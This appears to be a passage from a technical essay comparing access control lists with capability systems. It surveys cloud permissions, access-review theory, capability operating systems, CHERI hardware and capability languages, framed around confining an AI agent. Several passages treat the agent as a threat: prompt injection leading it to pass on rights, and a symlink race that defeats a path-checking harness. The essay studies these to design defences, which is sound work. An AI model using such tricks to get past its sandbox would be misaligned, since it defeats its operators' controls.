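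The internal analysis checks resources daily, so an agent that runs for ten minutes could gain and lose access between checks. It also doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. A company that created a new identity for each of 300 agent runs a day, and never deleted any, would pass that limit in less than eight months.

Access can also depend on a chain of roles. An AWS identity can temporarily take on a role and use its permissions. Suppose the invoice agent can take on a reporting role, which can take on the payroll role. The agent can then reach the payroll file even if the file's policy mentions only the payroll role. *SkyEye* (2025) argues that common analysis tools underestimate access because they examine identities separately and don't fully follow such chains. A snapshot of permissions can also mislead if someone has extra permissions only while installing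 new software.

Even a short policy can be hard to interpret. The entry `s3:*` grants all 106 actions in Amazon's S3 storage service. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) compared the policies of 789 open-source AWS applications with the permissions their code appeared to need, and found unnecessary permissions in 47.7% of the applications. On average, an application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two. More than half the applications had no excess, so a minority with very broad policies must account for most of that average.

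The problem is worse when functions share a policy. In one application, five functions shared six permissions for a database table, although each needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Across the study, applications with a single shared policy had about 96 times the permissions they needed, while those with a separate policy for each function had 3.6 times.

Cloud providers maintain some policies, so these can change without the customer editing them. In December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to the standard policy for its support role, which was supposed to see only metadata.

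### Who could gain access later

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that an ACL "apparently" answers the question of who can access a segment. They added the qualifier because they had not yet described who could change the list. Anyone who can edit the payroll file's list can add a reader at any time. If control over lists is hierarchical, someone who can change access near the top can grant themselves access to everything below. In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample, 18.8% of applications had unnecessary permissions that an attacker could use to gain further access.

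To predict future access, software has to account for every sequence of changes the rules allow. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can do this for every possible set of rules. In their model, a system has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in the access matrix and then makes changes, such as adding a right or creating a subject. The algorithm would have to determine whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that didn't contain it before.

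The proof uses the access matrix to imitate a computer. A line of subjects represents the cells of the computer's memory, and each subject holds a right that stands for the symbol in its cell. Another right marks the computer's current position and state. The commands change these rights as the program would change the computer's memory, so a chosen right appears only if the program reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will reach that state, so none can always tell whether the right will appear.

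Harrison and colleagues emphasised that people could still analyse individual systems and restricted sets of rules. They studied one restriction that allows each command to make only one change. This makes the question decidable but is too severe for most systems. Under it, a program couldn't create a file and become its owner in one command.

The take-grant model, which draws rights as arrows on a graph, is more practical because it fixes the rules in advance. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing rights:

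1. Take: if Alice has the "take" right over Bob, she can copy any right Bob has.
2. Grant: if Alice has the "grant" right over Bob, she can give him any right she has.
3. Create: Alice can create a new subject or resource and give herself any rights over it.
4. Remove: Alice can give up rights she has.

Rights can sometimes travel against the direction of an arrow. Suppose Alice can grant rights to Bob, but Bob can't grant rights to Alice. Alice can create a mailbox and give Bob the right to put capabilities in it. Bob puts in his capability for the payroll file, and Alice takes it out. A "take" or "grant" arrow in either direction therefore lets two cooperating subjects share all their rights. An algorithm can treat connected subjects as a single group, then check how the groups connect through resources.

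Assuming that subjects will cooperate in passing on rights is pessimistic for people but sensible for agents, because a prompt injection might cause an agent to hand over any right it can. Researchers have also worked out when someone could obtain a right without any of its original holders granting it.

Bishop uses separate rules for information, because someone can learn what is in a file without gaining access to it. If an agent can read the payroll file and write to a notes file that Bob can read, Bob could learn everyone's salary. Reviewing only the rights to the payroll file would not reveal this.

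Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* disputes the widespread belief that Harrison and colleagues' proof also covers ordinary owner-controlled ACLs. Its counterexample is Graham and Denning's scheme, in which owners grant rights and can let others pass them on.

| Rules for changing rights | Can an algorithm always tell who could gain access? |
|---|---|
| Any commands the designer chooses | No |
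| Any commands, but none that create subjects or resources | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
| Graham and Denning's rules for owners | Yes, in time proportional to the cube of the input's size |
| Take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the graph |

If a company's scripts edit its access lists, a reviewer has to include those scripts in the rules, and the efficient algorithms may no longer apply.

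A reviewer also has to decide whom to trust, since the payroll file's owner could give anyone access. Harrison and colleagues suggested removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing it. Li and Tripunitara point out that this is a mistake, because a trusted subject can still be an intermediary in changes that others start. The test should assume only that trusted subjects won't start any changes.

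### Who used it

An ACL system has to identify the account behind each request, so it can easily log it. If somebody misuses the payroll file, Dana can see which account did it and suspend that account. In a basic capability system, the file's owner sees only that the request came with a valid capability. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that systems lost some accountability once a program's capabilities replaced its user's name.

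*Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) called this the remaining unrefuted criticism of object capabilities and responded with Horton, a protocol that records who is responsible for each delegated capability. Each party puts its own intermediary objects between its programs and everyone else's. A "proxy" handles outgoing requests and a "stub" handles incoming ones.

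Suppose Alice has access to Carol's wiki page and wants to share it with Bob:

1. Alice's proxy asks Carol's stub to create a new stub for Bob.
2. Carol's side creates the stub, labels it with Bob's identity, and seals it in a package that only Bob can open.
3. Alice's proxy sends the package to Bob's stub, which logs that Alice made the request.
4. Bob's side opens the package, confirms that the new stub came from Carol, and creates a proxy labelled "Carol".

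When Bob edits the page, Carol's log now shows Bob as responsible. If Bob vandalises it, Carol can switch off Bob's stub without affecting Alice. The package has to be sealed because Alice could otherwise use Bob's stub and let Bob take the blame.

Horton doesn't require changes to the programs, but Carol's side must take part in every delegation. Alice can also skip the protocol and let Bob use her own stub, in which case Carol will hold Alice responsible for whatever Bob does. And if Carol doesn't know Bob, "Bob" might be another name for Alice. With Horton, Carol therefore knows whom to hold responsible, but she may not know who actually made a request.

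Horton also helps with access review, because Carol's stubs amount to a list of the people who have received access through the protocol. Like an ACL, this list omits anyone for whom Alice secretly makes requests.

Identity-based logs have a similar weakness when several people or programs share an account. Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey, found that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities, with some doing both. In the same survey, 68% couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* reports that 21% of organisations used shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions to govern agents' access, though the survey question was somewhat different.

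Many organisations don't have an up-to-date list of their agents either. In a survey of 285 IT and security professionals in late 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry. Strata, the company behind that survey, sells identity products, as do Aembit and Okta, so all three have an interest in these findings. Still, an ACL system's advantage in accountability depends on giving agents separate identities, and many organisations evidently don't.

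### Reviewing the invoice agent

Suppose an auditor wants to check Dana's invoice agent. The table compares an agent that has its own service account with one that uses references that the harness holds.

| What the auditor wants to know | Service account and ACLs | References |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the invoice folder? | Read the folder's list, then work through groups, roles and inherited permissions | Search the reference tables of every run |
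| What can this agent reach? | Search for the account, its groups and its roles in every service | Read the run's table |
| Who could gain access to the folder? | Find out who can change the list, or the groups and roles on it | Trace the connections from everyone who has a reference |
| Who opened the March invoice? | Read the account name in the file service's log | Read the harness's log, if it records the run and the reference used |

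The most urgent question about an agent is often what it can reach, and references make that much easier to answer. The invoice run's table has just two entries, but the auditor also has to check the mail wrapper's code and the harness's own access to Dana's mail.

An auditor can find everyone who can read the folder if one harness stores all the references and records every transfer to a helper. The harness's tables then work much like segments that hold capabilities. But if an agent has passed a token to another company's service, the auditor can't search that company's storage for copies.

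The mail service may record only that Dana sent a message. To connect the message to the agent, the harness has to log which run sent it, which reference the run used and who granted that reference. Agent systems such as AGENTCAP keep audit records. Dana could also keep a readable access list and have the harness generate references from that list, which is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

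## Have capability operating systems and processors worked?

Engineers have built capability systems since the 1960s, so anyone choosing a design for agents has a long record to study. Useful measures are whether anyone has shown that a system is secure, how fast it runs, how much existing software has to change, and who uses it. The best capability systems do well on security and speed. They are much less widely adopted, more because of the need to change existing software and weak demand than because of any flaw in capabilities.

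### Early machines and the iAPX 432

Early capability machines did much of the checking in hardware. The British company Plessey designed its System 250 to control telephone exchanges, and Maurice Wilkes and colleagues at Cambridge built the experimental CAP computer. IBM's System/38, announced in 1978, used tagged pointers and sold well as a business computer.

Intel's iAPX 432, from 1981, did the most to give capabilities a reputation for being slow. Intel designed the processor itself to manage objects and protect them from one another, and every access to memory went through a capability. In benchmarks, the 432 ran several times slower than ordinary processors of the time, such as Motorola's 68000.

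In 1988 Robert Colwell, Edward Gehringer and E. Douglas Jensen worked out why the 432 was slow, and much of the reason had nothing to do with capabilities. The compiler used the processor's slowest kind of procedure call, which set up a new protected environment, even where a faster call would have worked. The processor had no registers for ordinary data, so it kept going back to memory. Its instructions could also start at any bit, which made them slow to decode. The capability checks slowed the machine too, especially when one protected module called another, but a better compiler and fairly modest hardware changes would have made it much faster. The 432 is therefore weak evidence that capabilities have to be slow.

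### KeyKOS and EROS

KeyKOS came from Tymshare, the company whose compiler overwrote the company's billing file. It ran in production on IBM mainframes from 1983. EROS brought the same design to ordinary PCs in the 1990s. In both systems, programs access everything, including their own memory, through capabilities.

When a Unix machine restarts, each program opens its files again by name. In a capability system, a program may use only the references it holds, so after a restart something has to give it the right ones again. EROS avoids this problem by regularly saving the whole system to disk, including every running program and its capabilities, and resuming from the saved state. Shapiro calls this the simplest route to a secure start-up, because nobody has to show that a start-up procedure hands out the right authority each time.

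EROS was also fast. Programs in such a system constantly call one another, so the speed of a call matters. Shapiro reported in 2004 that a typical call took no measurably longer than one in L4, a small kernel known for its speed. The usual call carries one capability and its reply carries none, so the kernel has little extra work to do.

Few people used either system, and EROS remained a research project. Shapiro remarked in his slides that people had "conclusively discredited" capabilities two or three times a decade, yet the idea persisted. He also noted that L4's developers had decided to make its next version a capability system.

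### seL4

seL4 came out of the L4 family and has the strongest security evidence of any capability system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, behaves as its specification requires. This took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the proof tools. The proof rules out whole classes of bugs in the kernel, such as buffer overflows, and the later proofs about the spread of authority build on it.

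The proof assumes that the hardware works as documented and that the start-up code is correct. It applies only to certain processors and configurations, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing. It also doesn't show which capabilities a designer should hand out. If the designer of an aircraft gives the camera software a capability for the flight controls, seL4 will let the camera software use it.

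Boeing and others tested seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird, for the US defence research agency DARPA. Rewriting all the helicopter's software would have been impractical, so the engineers ran existing Linux software in virtual machines on top of seL4 and moved the most critical parts out of them. Professional attackers with full control of one virtual machine couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight. Software in a virtual machine needs few changes, but everything inside the machine shares the same authority, so the benefit depends on how the engineers divide up the software.

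seL4 is fast for a kernel of its kind, and it has moved beyond research. The Chinese carmaker NIO, for example, uses it in its vehicle operating system, SkyOS. Most uses are in closed systems like these, where one organisation chooses all the software.

### Fuchsia

Google's Fuchsia is an attempt to build a general-purpose operating system around capabilities. Its kernel, Zircon, gives each process a private table of handles, which are much like file descriptors. Each handle carries a set of rights, and a process can make a copy of a handle with fewer rights.

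Programs on Fuchsia consist of components. Each component has a manifest, a file that lists the services and folders it needs, but listing something doesn't grant access to it. The component's parent has to offer it, and the parent must have received it from somewhere too. A system program called the component manager then makes the connection. The component sees its own small file tree, which contains only what it received. Its programmer can still use file paths, but they can't lead outside that tree.

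In May 2021 Google began replacing the Linux-based system on its first Nest Hub, a smart display, with Fuchsia. It later did the same on other Nest Hub models. Owners saw almost no difference, because Google controlled the applications as well as the operating system and could change both together. For software it doesn't control, Google built Starnix, a layer that runs Linux programs on Fuchsia. Google's phones still run Android.

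### Capsicum

In *Capsicum* (2010), Watson, Anderson and colleagues took a more cautious approach, adding capabilities to FreeBSD, a descendant of Unix, so that developers could convert one program at a time and leave the rest unchanged.

The first of Capsicum's two main parts is capability mode, which a process enters by calling `cap_enter()`. After that, the process can't use any global namespace, meaning any set of names shared by all programs, so it can't open a file by its full path, signal another process by its number or connect to a network address. It can't leave capability mode, and any process it starts is in that mode too.

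The second part is a set of rights on each file descriptor. Ordinary descriptors carry more authority than they appear to. For instance, a program that opens a file only for reading may still be able to change the file's permissions through the descriptor. Capsicum lets a program choose from about 60 rights, such as reading, writing and moving to another position in the file. A program can remove rights from a descriptor before passing it on, but no program can add them back.

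A descriptor can also refer to a folder. If descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`, a process in capability mode can open `libc.so.7` relative to descriptor 4, but not `../etc/passwd`. The designers blocked all paths containing `..`, including harmless ones, because two sandboxed programs working together might otherwise escape by moving folders during a lookup.

A program therefore does its work in this order:

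1. It opens everything it will need, using the user's normal authority.
2. It removes the rights it won't need from each descriptor.
3. It calls `cap_enter()`.
4. It starts to process untrusted data.

This suits `tcpdump`, which displays network traffic and has a history of security holes in the code that interprets it. Watson and colleagues first added a two-line call to `cap_enter()` just before the main loop. They then found with an inspection tool that the program could still read from the user's terminal, including key presses, so they removed that right. Looking up the names of computers also failed, because the standard library did not open its settings file until it needed it, when the program was already in capability mode. They fixed this by sending lookups to a separate local service. The whole conversion took about ten lines. *A Taste of Capsicum*, the later journal version, explains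 that an attacker who exploits a buffer overflow in `tcpdump` no longer gains free access to files and the network.

The compression program `gzip` was harder to sandbox because it opens files throughout its run. Watson and colleagues split it into one part that opens files and a sandboxed part that compresses them, which added 409 lines of code, or about 16%. At first the new version was unexpectedly faster because they had forgotten to pass the compression level into the sandbox, so it used the wrong method. The compiler could not detect this mistake.

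Once they had fixed this, each run took about 2.4 milliseconds longer than before, whatever the file size. For files of around half a megabyte, the two versions' times were within 5% of each other. Checking the rights on a descriptor added about 0.06 microseconds to each operation, which made simple operations 4% to 10% slower.

### Six ways to sandbox a browser

The Chromium web browser offers an unusually direct comparison with ACLs. It displays web pages in separate processes, and by 2010 its developers had used several mechanisms to restrict them. Watson and colleagues added Capsicum and compared all six:

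| System and mechanism | Lines of code | What the sandboxed process could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, ACLs | 22,350 | Use the network and read some USB sticks |
| Linux, `chroot` | 605 | Use the network and some shared memory |
| Mac OS X, Seatbelt | 560 | Use broad rights, including all named shared memory or none |
| Linux, SELinux | 200 | Read everything in `/etc` and interfere with other sandboxes |
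| Linux, seccomp | 11,301 | Read any file the user could read |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 | Use only the descriptors it held |

The Windows sandbox ran each page under an identity that appeared on no access list. The identity did not restrict access to resources that had no list, such as network connections and USB sticks in an older format. This weakness is relevant to agents because the design is close to giving each run of an agent its own account.

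The line counts overstate Capsicum's advantage. Capsicum's designers made the comparison, and Chromium's developers had already done the hard work of dividing the browser into processes. Most of the Windows code forwarded blocked requests to a trusted process. The counts also depend on what is included; Anderson later wrote in *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* that the SELinux policy in the same comparison ran to thousands of lines. Still, the Capsicum sandbox took only 100 lines in a program of more than four million, and it was stricter than the others.

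### How many programs adopted it

Few developers took up the offer. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, searched the source code of packages for four operating systems in 2023. They also counted the sandboxed processes running just after a clean installation started up:

| Operating system | Mechanism | Packages that use it directly | Sandboxed processes after start-up |
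|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | seccomp | 406 of 59,893 (0.68%) | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | seccomp | 396 of 63,706 (0.62%) | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | pledge and unveil | 114 of 7,700 (1.48%) | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | Capsicum | 43 of 30,763 (0.14%) | 3 of 47 |

Debian's package count includes 97 packages of Firefox, most for different languages. The FreeBSD and OpenBSD counts leave out core programs that come with the operating system, and DevSecFlops' *source code sandboxing* (2025) reports fairly good uptake of Capsicum among FreeBSD's own programs. But the start-up counts do include core programs, and FreeBSD does badly there too. Only 34 of the 43 packages that use Capsicum call `cap_enter()`, and the others just limit the rights on descriptors.

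The low numbers for every system suggest that the main obstacle is sandboxing itself, whatever the mechanism. Alhindi and Hallett point out that developers have to know which files and system calls a program uses, which is difficult for a large one, and may have to split the program into several processes.

Unlike Capsicum, pledge doesn't pass a program's restrictions on to the programs it starts. A program using pledge names the categories of system calls it will use from then on, such as basic input and output or reading files, and the system normally kills it if it uses any others. A companion call, unveil, limits it to certain folders. Capsicum took the least code in one server program, `gmid`. It needed 28 lines, compared with 96 for pledge and unveil together and 549 for seccomp, which filters individual system calls. But because Capsicum's restrictions are inherited, the developer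 had to split `gmid` in two to let it run external scripts. With pledge, the developer could sandbox both parts separately.

Anderson, who helped design Capsicum, thinks pledge's greatest weakness is that a restricted program can keep the right to run other programs. An attacker who takes over such a program can start a new one without the restrictions. Anderson also objects that the permission to write files covers any file the user may write to. Developers nevertheless adopted pledge far more widely than Capsicum, which suggests that many of them will accept a weaker guarantee if it fits their existing programs. DevSecFlops suggests that pledge spread partly because OpenBSD's own developers maintain its versions of other people's software and can add the pledge calls themselves.

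### CHERI's pointers

CHERI puts capabilities into the processor again, but without most of the 432's machinery. In an ordinary C program, a pointer is just a number that gives a position in memory. If a buffer holds 16 bytes and a bug makes the program read 64, the processor returns the 16 bytes and whatever follows them in memory, perhaps a password.

Besides its hidden tag, a CHERI pointer records the start and end of the memory it covers and what the program may do there. The program can derive a pointer to a smaller area but can't extend a pointer's bounds, as CHERIoT's makers explain. When the buggy program tries to read byte 17, the processor stops it.

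Most C code needs few changes to run on CHERI, because programmers rarely depend on how pointers are represented. In 2021 Robert Watson, Ben Laurie and Alex Richardson adapted about six million lines of desktop software to CHERI and had to change only 0.026% of them. The work took one engineer about three months. They tested the result only lightly, so more problems could appear in daily use.

The main drawback is that pointers double in size, from 64 bits to 128, so they take up more memory and cache. In 2019 Brooks Davis and colleagues found that setting up a PostgreSQL database took 6.8% more processor cycles on an early prototype. The overhead can be higher for programs with many pointers, and revoking old pointers adds to it.

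These figures mostly concern memory safety. CHERI can also divide a program into compartments that hold different capabilities, which is closer to what an agent's designer would want for confining a plug-in or a library. DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the UK government, describes this use as less mature.

### CHERI products in 2026

After years of simulators and prototypes, CHERI has only just reached the market. Arm built Morello, an experimental desktop system that many companies and universities received for evaluation, according to the CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge. RISC-V International's *Codasip announces first commercial implementation of CHERI memory protection* (2023) reports the first commercial version for RISC-V, an open processor standard. Codasip licenses processor designs for other companies to build into chips.

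CHERIoT (2025) released a stable specification for small devices in November. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced in March that the first chips to follow the specification had come back from the factory. The chips' maker, SCI Semiconductor, had orders worth more than £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million by September, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept* (2026). These figures appear to come from the company, and they are tiny for the chip industry.

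Larger processors are further behind. The open-source design CHERI-Mocha is still a prototype that runs in simulation or on reprogrammable chips. Orensanz Martinez (2026) says in *Mocha at CHERI Blossoms 2026* that the project behind it will continue until 2028.

The common standard is also late. Under RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan*, a technical committee was to approve it in August 2025, but a year later the draft was still at version 0.9.9, according to the notes to that month's update, *Release with small clarifications following v0.9.9-ar20260707* (2026). The draft lists support for hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines in data centres, as experimental.

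The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) concludes that most organisations are still evaluating CHERI or running prototypes and early pilots. Software has advanced faster than hardware. Few production chips are available, the tools are fragmented, and commercial demand is limited. This is fairly candid for an organisation that exists to promote CHERI.

### Why access control lists stayed dominant

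Slow performance once counted against capabilities, both in the 432 and in the microkernels of the 1980s and 1990s, which moved much of the operating system into separate programs that sent each other messages. Watson and colleagues say that makers of mainstream systems largely rejected microkernels because conventional kernels were faster. EROS, seL4 and Capsicum have since shown that capability checks can be fast, so speed doesn't explain why developers still avoid capabilities.

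A harder technical problem is dividing up a program, which Watson and colleagues call the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches. Developers have to decide which part needs which resources, make the parts communicate by messages, and debug several processes at once. ACLs let them put all of this off, because a program that runs with all of the user's permissions nearly always works the first time.

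Compatibility is probably the biggest cause. Anderson traces it to the move from Multics, an ambitious 1960s system, to the simpler and more portable Unix. Unix mainly protected users from one another, which made sense when many people shared a machine, and user accounts with file permissions did this reasonably well. Once people had their own computers, the main danger became a malicious document or a compromised program running in the owner's account. By then, a vast amount of software assumed that any part of a program could open any of the user's files by name at any time. The failed name lookup in `tcpdump` came from this assumption.

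DSIT describes a market deadlock in which chip makers won't build hardware that has no software, developers won't write software for hardware that doesn't exist, and customers don't ask for either because they don't know the risks. In phones, CHERI would also have to compete for space on the chip with features that buyers notice. DSIT expected CHERI to appear first in small embedded devices, which are cheaper to design and often have less old software. The ICENI chip fits that prediction.

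The exceptions tend to be cases where a single organisation controlled both the software and the system underneath it. This was true of IBM with the System/38, Google with the Nest Hub, and the helicopter's engineers. OpenBSD has the same advantage with a mechanism that isn't based on capabilities.

### The agent's machine and everyone else's

An agent's harness is new software under one developer's control, so it avoids much of the compatibility problem. The developer can design its tools from the start to receive open folders instead of paths. This also closes a gap that a harness can easily leave when it checks paths itself.

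Suppose Dana's harness allows the agent to write only in `/invoices/drafts`. The agent asks to write to `/invoices/drafts/summary`, and the harness checks and approves the path. Before the tool opens the file, a script that the agent started earlier replaces `summary` with a link to the payroll, so the tool overwrites the payroll. Anderson shows that the same kind of race defeats sandboxes that check file names separately from opening them. Capsicum avoids it because the kernel enforces the limit during the lookup. Dana's harness could open the drafts folder once and have the kernel resolve every later name inside it.

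However, agents mostly run old software. A coding agent uses compilers, test programs and version control, which all expect to find files by name. A developer who puts them in a strict sandbox will repeatedly run into the `tcpdump` problem. Fuchsia's private file trees are a more promising model, and containers already provide something similar on Linux. With either, the agent and its tools can use ordinary paths in a tree that contains only the project.

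Dana's operating system can't limit what happens on someone else's server. Capsicum can restrict a process to sending and receiving data over one open connection, but if that connection is logged in to the mail service as Dana, the process can still read every message and write to anyone. The kernel treats the connection as one descriptor with rights to send and receive, and only the mail service has a record of what the login permits.

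The operating system can keep the agent away from that connection. Dana's mail wrapper could run as a separate process that holds the logged-in connection, while the agent's process holds only a channel to the wrapper. Code that the agent runs then can't reach the mail service or steal the login, even if it takes full control of the agent's process. seL4 could enforce this separation with more assurance than Linux, and CHERI could stop a memory bug in the wrapper from exposing the login.

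## Have capability languages and runtimes worked?

Operating systems mostly confine whole processes, but Dana's harness is a single program built partly from packages that strangers wrote. A package that formats dates normally runs with all of the harness's authority, including its login to the mail service.

Putting each package in its own process would help, but calls between processes are slow. *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) measured about 230 microseconds for a call to another process on a Windows PC, compared with 0.2 microseconds for a call within the same process. The Java programs tested crossed between more and less trusted code roughly 30,000 times per second of processor time. Moving the two sides into separate processes would have made those programs seven to nine times slower.

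Capability languages limit what each package can do, even when packages share a process. This has worked well for code written for these languages. Adding capabilities to existing languages and libraries has been harder and has left gaps that attackers could use.

### What a language has to remove

In an ordinary language, a module that summarises invoices can import a file library:

```
import files

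summarise(path):
    return shorten(files.open(path).read())
```

This version opens only the path it receives, but the next update could open the payroll as well, and the code that calls it would look the same. In a capability-safe language, the module has nothing to import and the caller must hand it an open file:

```
summarise(invoice):
    return shorten(invoice.read())
```

The second module can read that invoice and nothing else, provided that the language has no other way to reach a file. Its designers have to remove or restrict four common features:

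| Feature | What a module could do with it |
|---|---|
| Global access to files and the network | Open any file by name, or send data to any server |
| Forgeable pointers | Turn a number into a reference to another module's data |
| Unrestricted reflection (tools for inspecting a running program) | Read the private fields of other objects |
| Mutable shared globals | Leave a reference where an unrelated module can pick it up |

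The designers of E, the language Miller and Shapiro used for their examples, left these features out from the start. E can also use cryptography to pass references between machines, although Miller and Shapiro note the guarantees are somewhat weaker than on a single machine.

Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010) created *Joe-E* by banning the parts of Java that break capability rules. A checker reads each source file and rejects anything outside the permitted subset. Every Joe-E program is also a valid Java program, so programmers can keep their usual compiler and tools.

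Security reviews are much shorter in Joe-E than in Java. Suppose a program has a log that other code can add to but not alter. In Java, a reviewer has to read the entire program, because any part of it might use reflection to get at the log's private text. In Joe-E, the reviewer only has to read the few lines that define the log.

Joe-E can also run untrusted plug-ins. If an image decoder accepts only bytes and returns only pixels, a malicious decoder can return the wrong pixels but can't send the image anywhere, or even store it for the next call. It could still run forever, because Joe-E doesn't limit processor time or memory.

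### Taming a library

Removing global access to files requires checking every function in the standard library, a process Mettler and colleagues call "taming". Java's `File` class shows why this is difficult. The function that turns a string into a file obviously has to be removed, but so does `getParentFile()`, because a program with one file could use it repeatedly to reach the root of the file system.

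Another Java function takes a folder and a name and returns the file of that name in the folder. Capability programmers need this function, but if the folder is missing, Java treats the name as a full path and can open any file on the machine. Joe-E replaces the function with a wrapper that requires a folder.

Functions that break capability rules are easy to miss. A 2002 review of a browser written in E found that E's designers had accidentally allowed several. Mettler and colleagues consider taming, the process of choosing which library functions to allow, a substantial weakness of their approach, and they tamed only a small part of Java's library.

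Mettler and colleagues converted an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines to Joe-E and wrote a web server, Waterken, with about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java. The ordinary Java is not bound by Joe-E's rules, so it needs a full review. They give no speed measurements, but most of Joe-E's checks happen before the program runs. They found that the hardest part is designing a program so that each piece receives only what it needs, which few programmers have learned to do.

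### Caja and Hardened JavaScript

This protection matters even more in JavaScript, because web pages often include code from other companies. Google's Caja rewrote such code so that it could use only the objects the page gave it. According to Google, an embedded application could then exchange objects with the page but couldn't steal the page's cookies or redirect visitors to a phishing site.

Attackers could get past Caja when it and the browser interpreted the same text differently. For example, Caja renamed forbidden HTML elements instead of deleting them. Browsers treat the contents of some elements as plain text, so renaming such an element could make the browser read its contents as markup that Caja had never filtered (Reid, 2019, *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06*).

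Another flaw exposed Google Docs to malicious scripts. SecurityWeek reports that Google's first fix failed because an attacker could still disguise the word `window` by writing its first letter as the code `\u{77}`. Google fixed that too, but forgot to update the copy of Caja on one of its sites.

Google archived Caja in January 2021, saying that nobody had kept it up to date with web security research and that Google engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities. A filter between untrusted code and a browser needs constant maintenance because browsers keep changing.

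Hardened JavaScript, also known as SES, relies less on rewriting. A program first calls `lockdown()`, which freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, so that one package can't tamper with the lists or strings another package uses. The program can then create compartments, each with its own global names. Code in a compartment can't use the network unless somebody has put a network function among those names.

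LavaMoat, a tool from the makers of the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet, runs each third-party package in its own compartment. Attacks through packages are a serious problem. Krebs on Security (2025) reported in September that attackers had tricked a developer into giving up a login and added malicious code to at least 18 JavaScript packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The code was designed to steal cryptocurrency.

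LavaMoat limits each package to what a policy file allows. In an example from OtterSec's *How to survive supply-chain attacks*, a small package for encoding data gets one text-encoding function. If an attacker took over that package, their code couldn't contact a server. But a package that prepares payments could change the recipient without using anything outside its policy, so OtterSec's claim that malware in a package "cannot compromise the application" is too strong.

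OtterSec (2024) found a sandbox escape in LavaMoat too. A specially written comment could break out of the sandbox when LavaMoat's bundler combined packages into one file, and the attacker's code then ran as soon as the application loaded that file. MetaMask fixed the flaw by checking that each piece is valid JavaScript.

### How much access packages need

Two studies of Node.js, the usual way to run JavaScript on servers, suggest that strict limits would cause problems for few packages. Both use "capability" to mean a class of sensitive functions, such as all those that access files, rather than a reference.

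*NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) lists which of seven such classes each package may use and which other packages it may load. It stopped 66 of 67 known attacks and added less than a millisecond to each server request. In one of the attacks, a malicious version of `rate-map`, a package that converts numbers from one range to another, used the file system to alter a different package. NodeShield would have blocked this because converting numbers doesn't require files. The classes are broad, however, so a package with network access can contact any server.

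Xu and Møller (2026), in *Defensive Capability Analysis for JavaScript Libraries*, found that at least 72.9% of ordinary packages use no sensitive functions. Those packages could run in an empty compartment without anyone having to write a policy for them. Xu and Møller's runtime blocks a few JavaScript features that can hide what code does, and 98.2% of ordinary libraries still worked with it.

Checking packages one by one isn't enough, because a package's authority also depends on what the packages it uses can do. A popular package for copying data rebuilds objects from text, and specially crafted text can make it build a function that deletes every file on the machine. A malicious package could use this function without containing any sensitive code itself, so its own permissions would look harmless.

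### Java's security manager

Java's designers chose to control untrusted code by its identity and origin. They first needed this for applets, small programs that browsers downloaded from web pages. The security manager, as they later redesigned it, worked like this:

1. Java gave each piece of code a set of permissions, based on where it came from and who had signed it.
2. Before opening a file, the file library asked the security manager for a check.
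3. The security manager looked back through the chain of calls that had led to the request. If any caller lacked permission, it refused.
4. Trusted code could take responsibility for a request, and the search then stopped at that code.

Stack inspection prevents an untrusted program from getting a trusted program to open a file for it, and lets programmers keep opening files by name. Wallach and colleagues thought capabilities would fit the Java language easily but would require significant changes to its libraries and all the code that depended on them.

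Stack inspection misses some confused deputies because it considers only calls that are still in progress. *Stack Inspection* (Fournet and Gordon, 2002) gives the example of a trusted program that asks an untrusted one which file to display. The untrusted program returns the name "secrets" and finishes. When the trusted program opens that file, only trusted code is left on the stack, so the check succeeds. As with Tymshare's compiler, passing a reference instead of a name would prevent this.

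*JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), the proposal to retire Java's security manager, gives several reasons why few developers used it. A developer who wanted only to restrict which files a program could read also had to list every other permission the program needed. If a library needed a permission, the application calling it usually needed the same one. Many developers gave up and granted every permission. The checks were also slow, so Java left them off by default.

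Maintaining all this took a lot of work. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley count more than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries that had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 that had to claim extra ones. Even getting the local time could involve claiming an extra permission, because Java reads time zones from a file that the application might not be allowed to open. Meanwhile, browsers had stopped running applets, the main reason for the security manager. Since Java 24, released in March 2025, nobody can switch it on.

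The withdrawal is better evidence about central lists of permissions than about capabilities, which Java's libraries never fully adopted. But Joe-E's designers faced a similar burden, since somebody has to check each library function under either model. Java's maintainers now recommend confining the whole program from outside, with containers or the operating system. That protects the rest of the machine but not one package from another.

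### Programs that start with nothing

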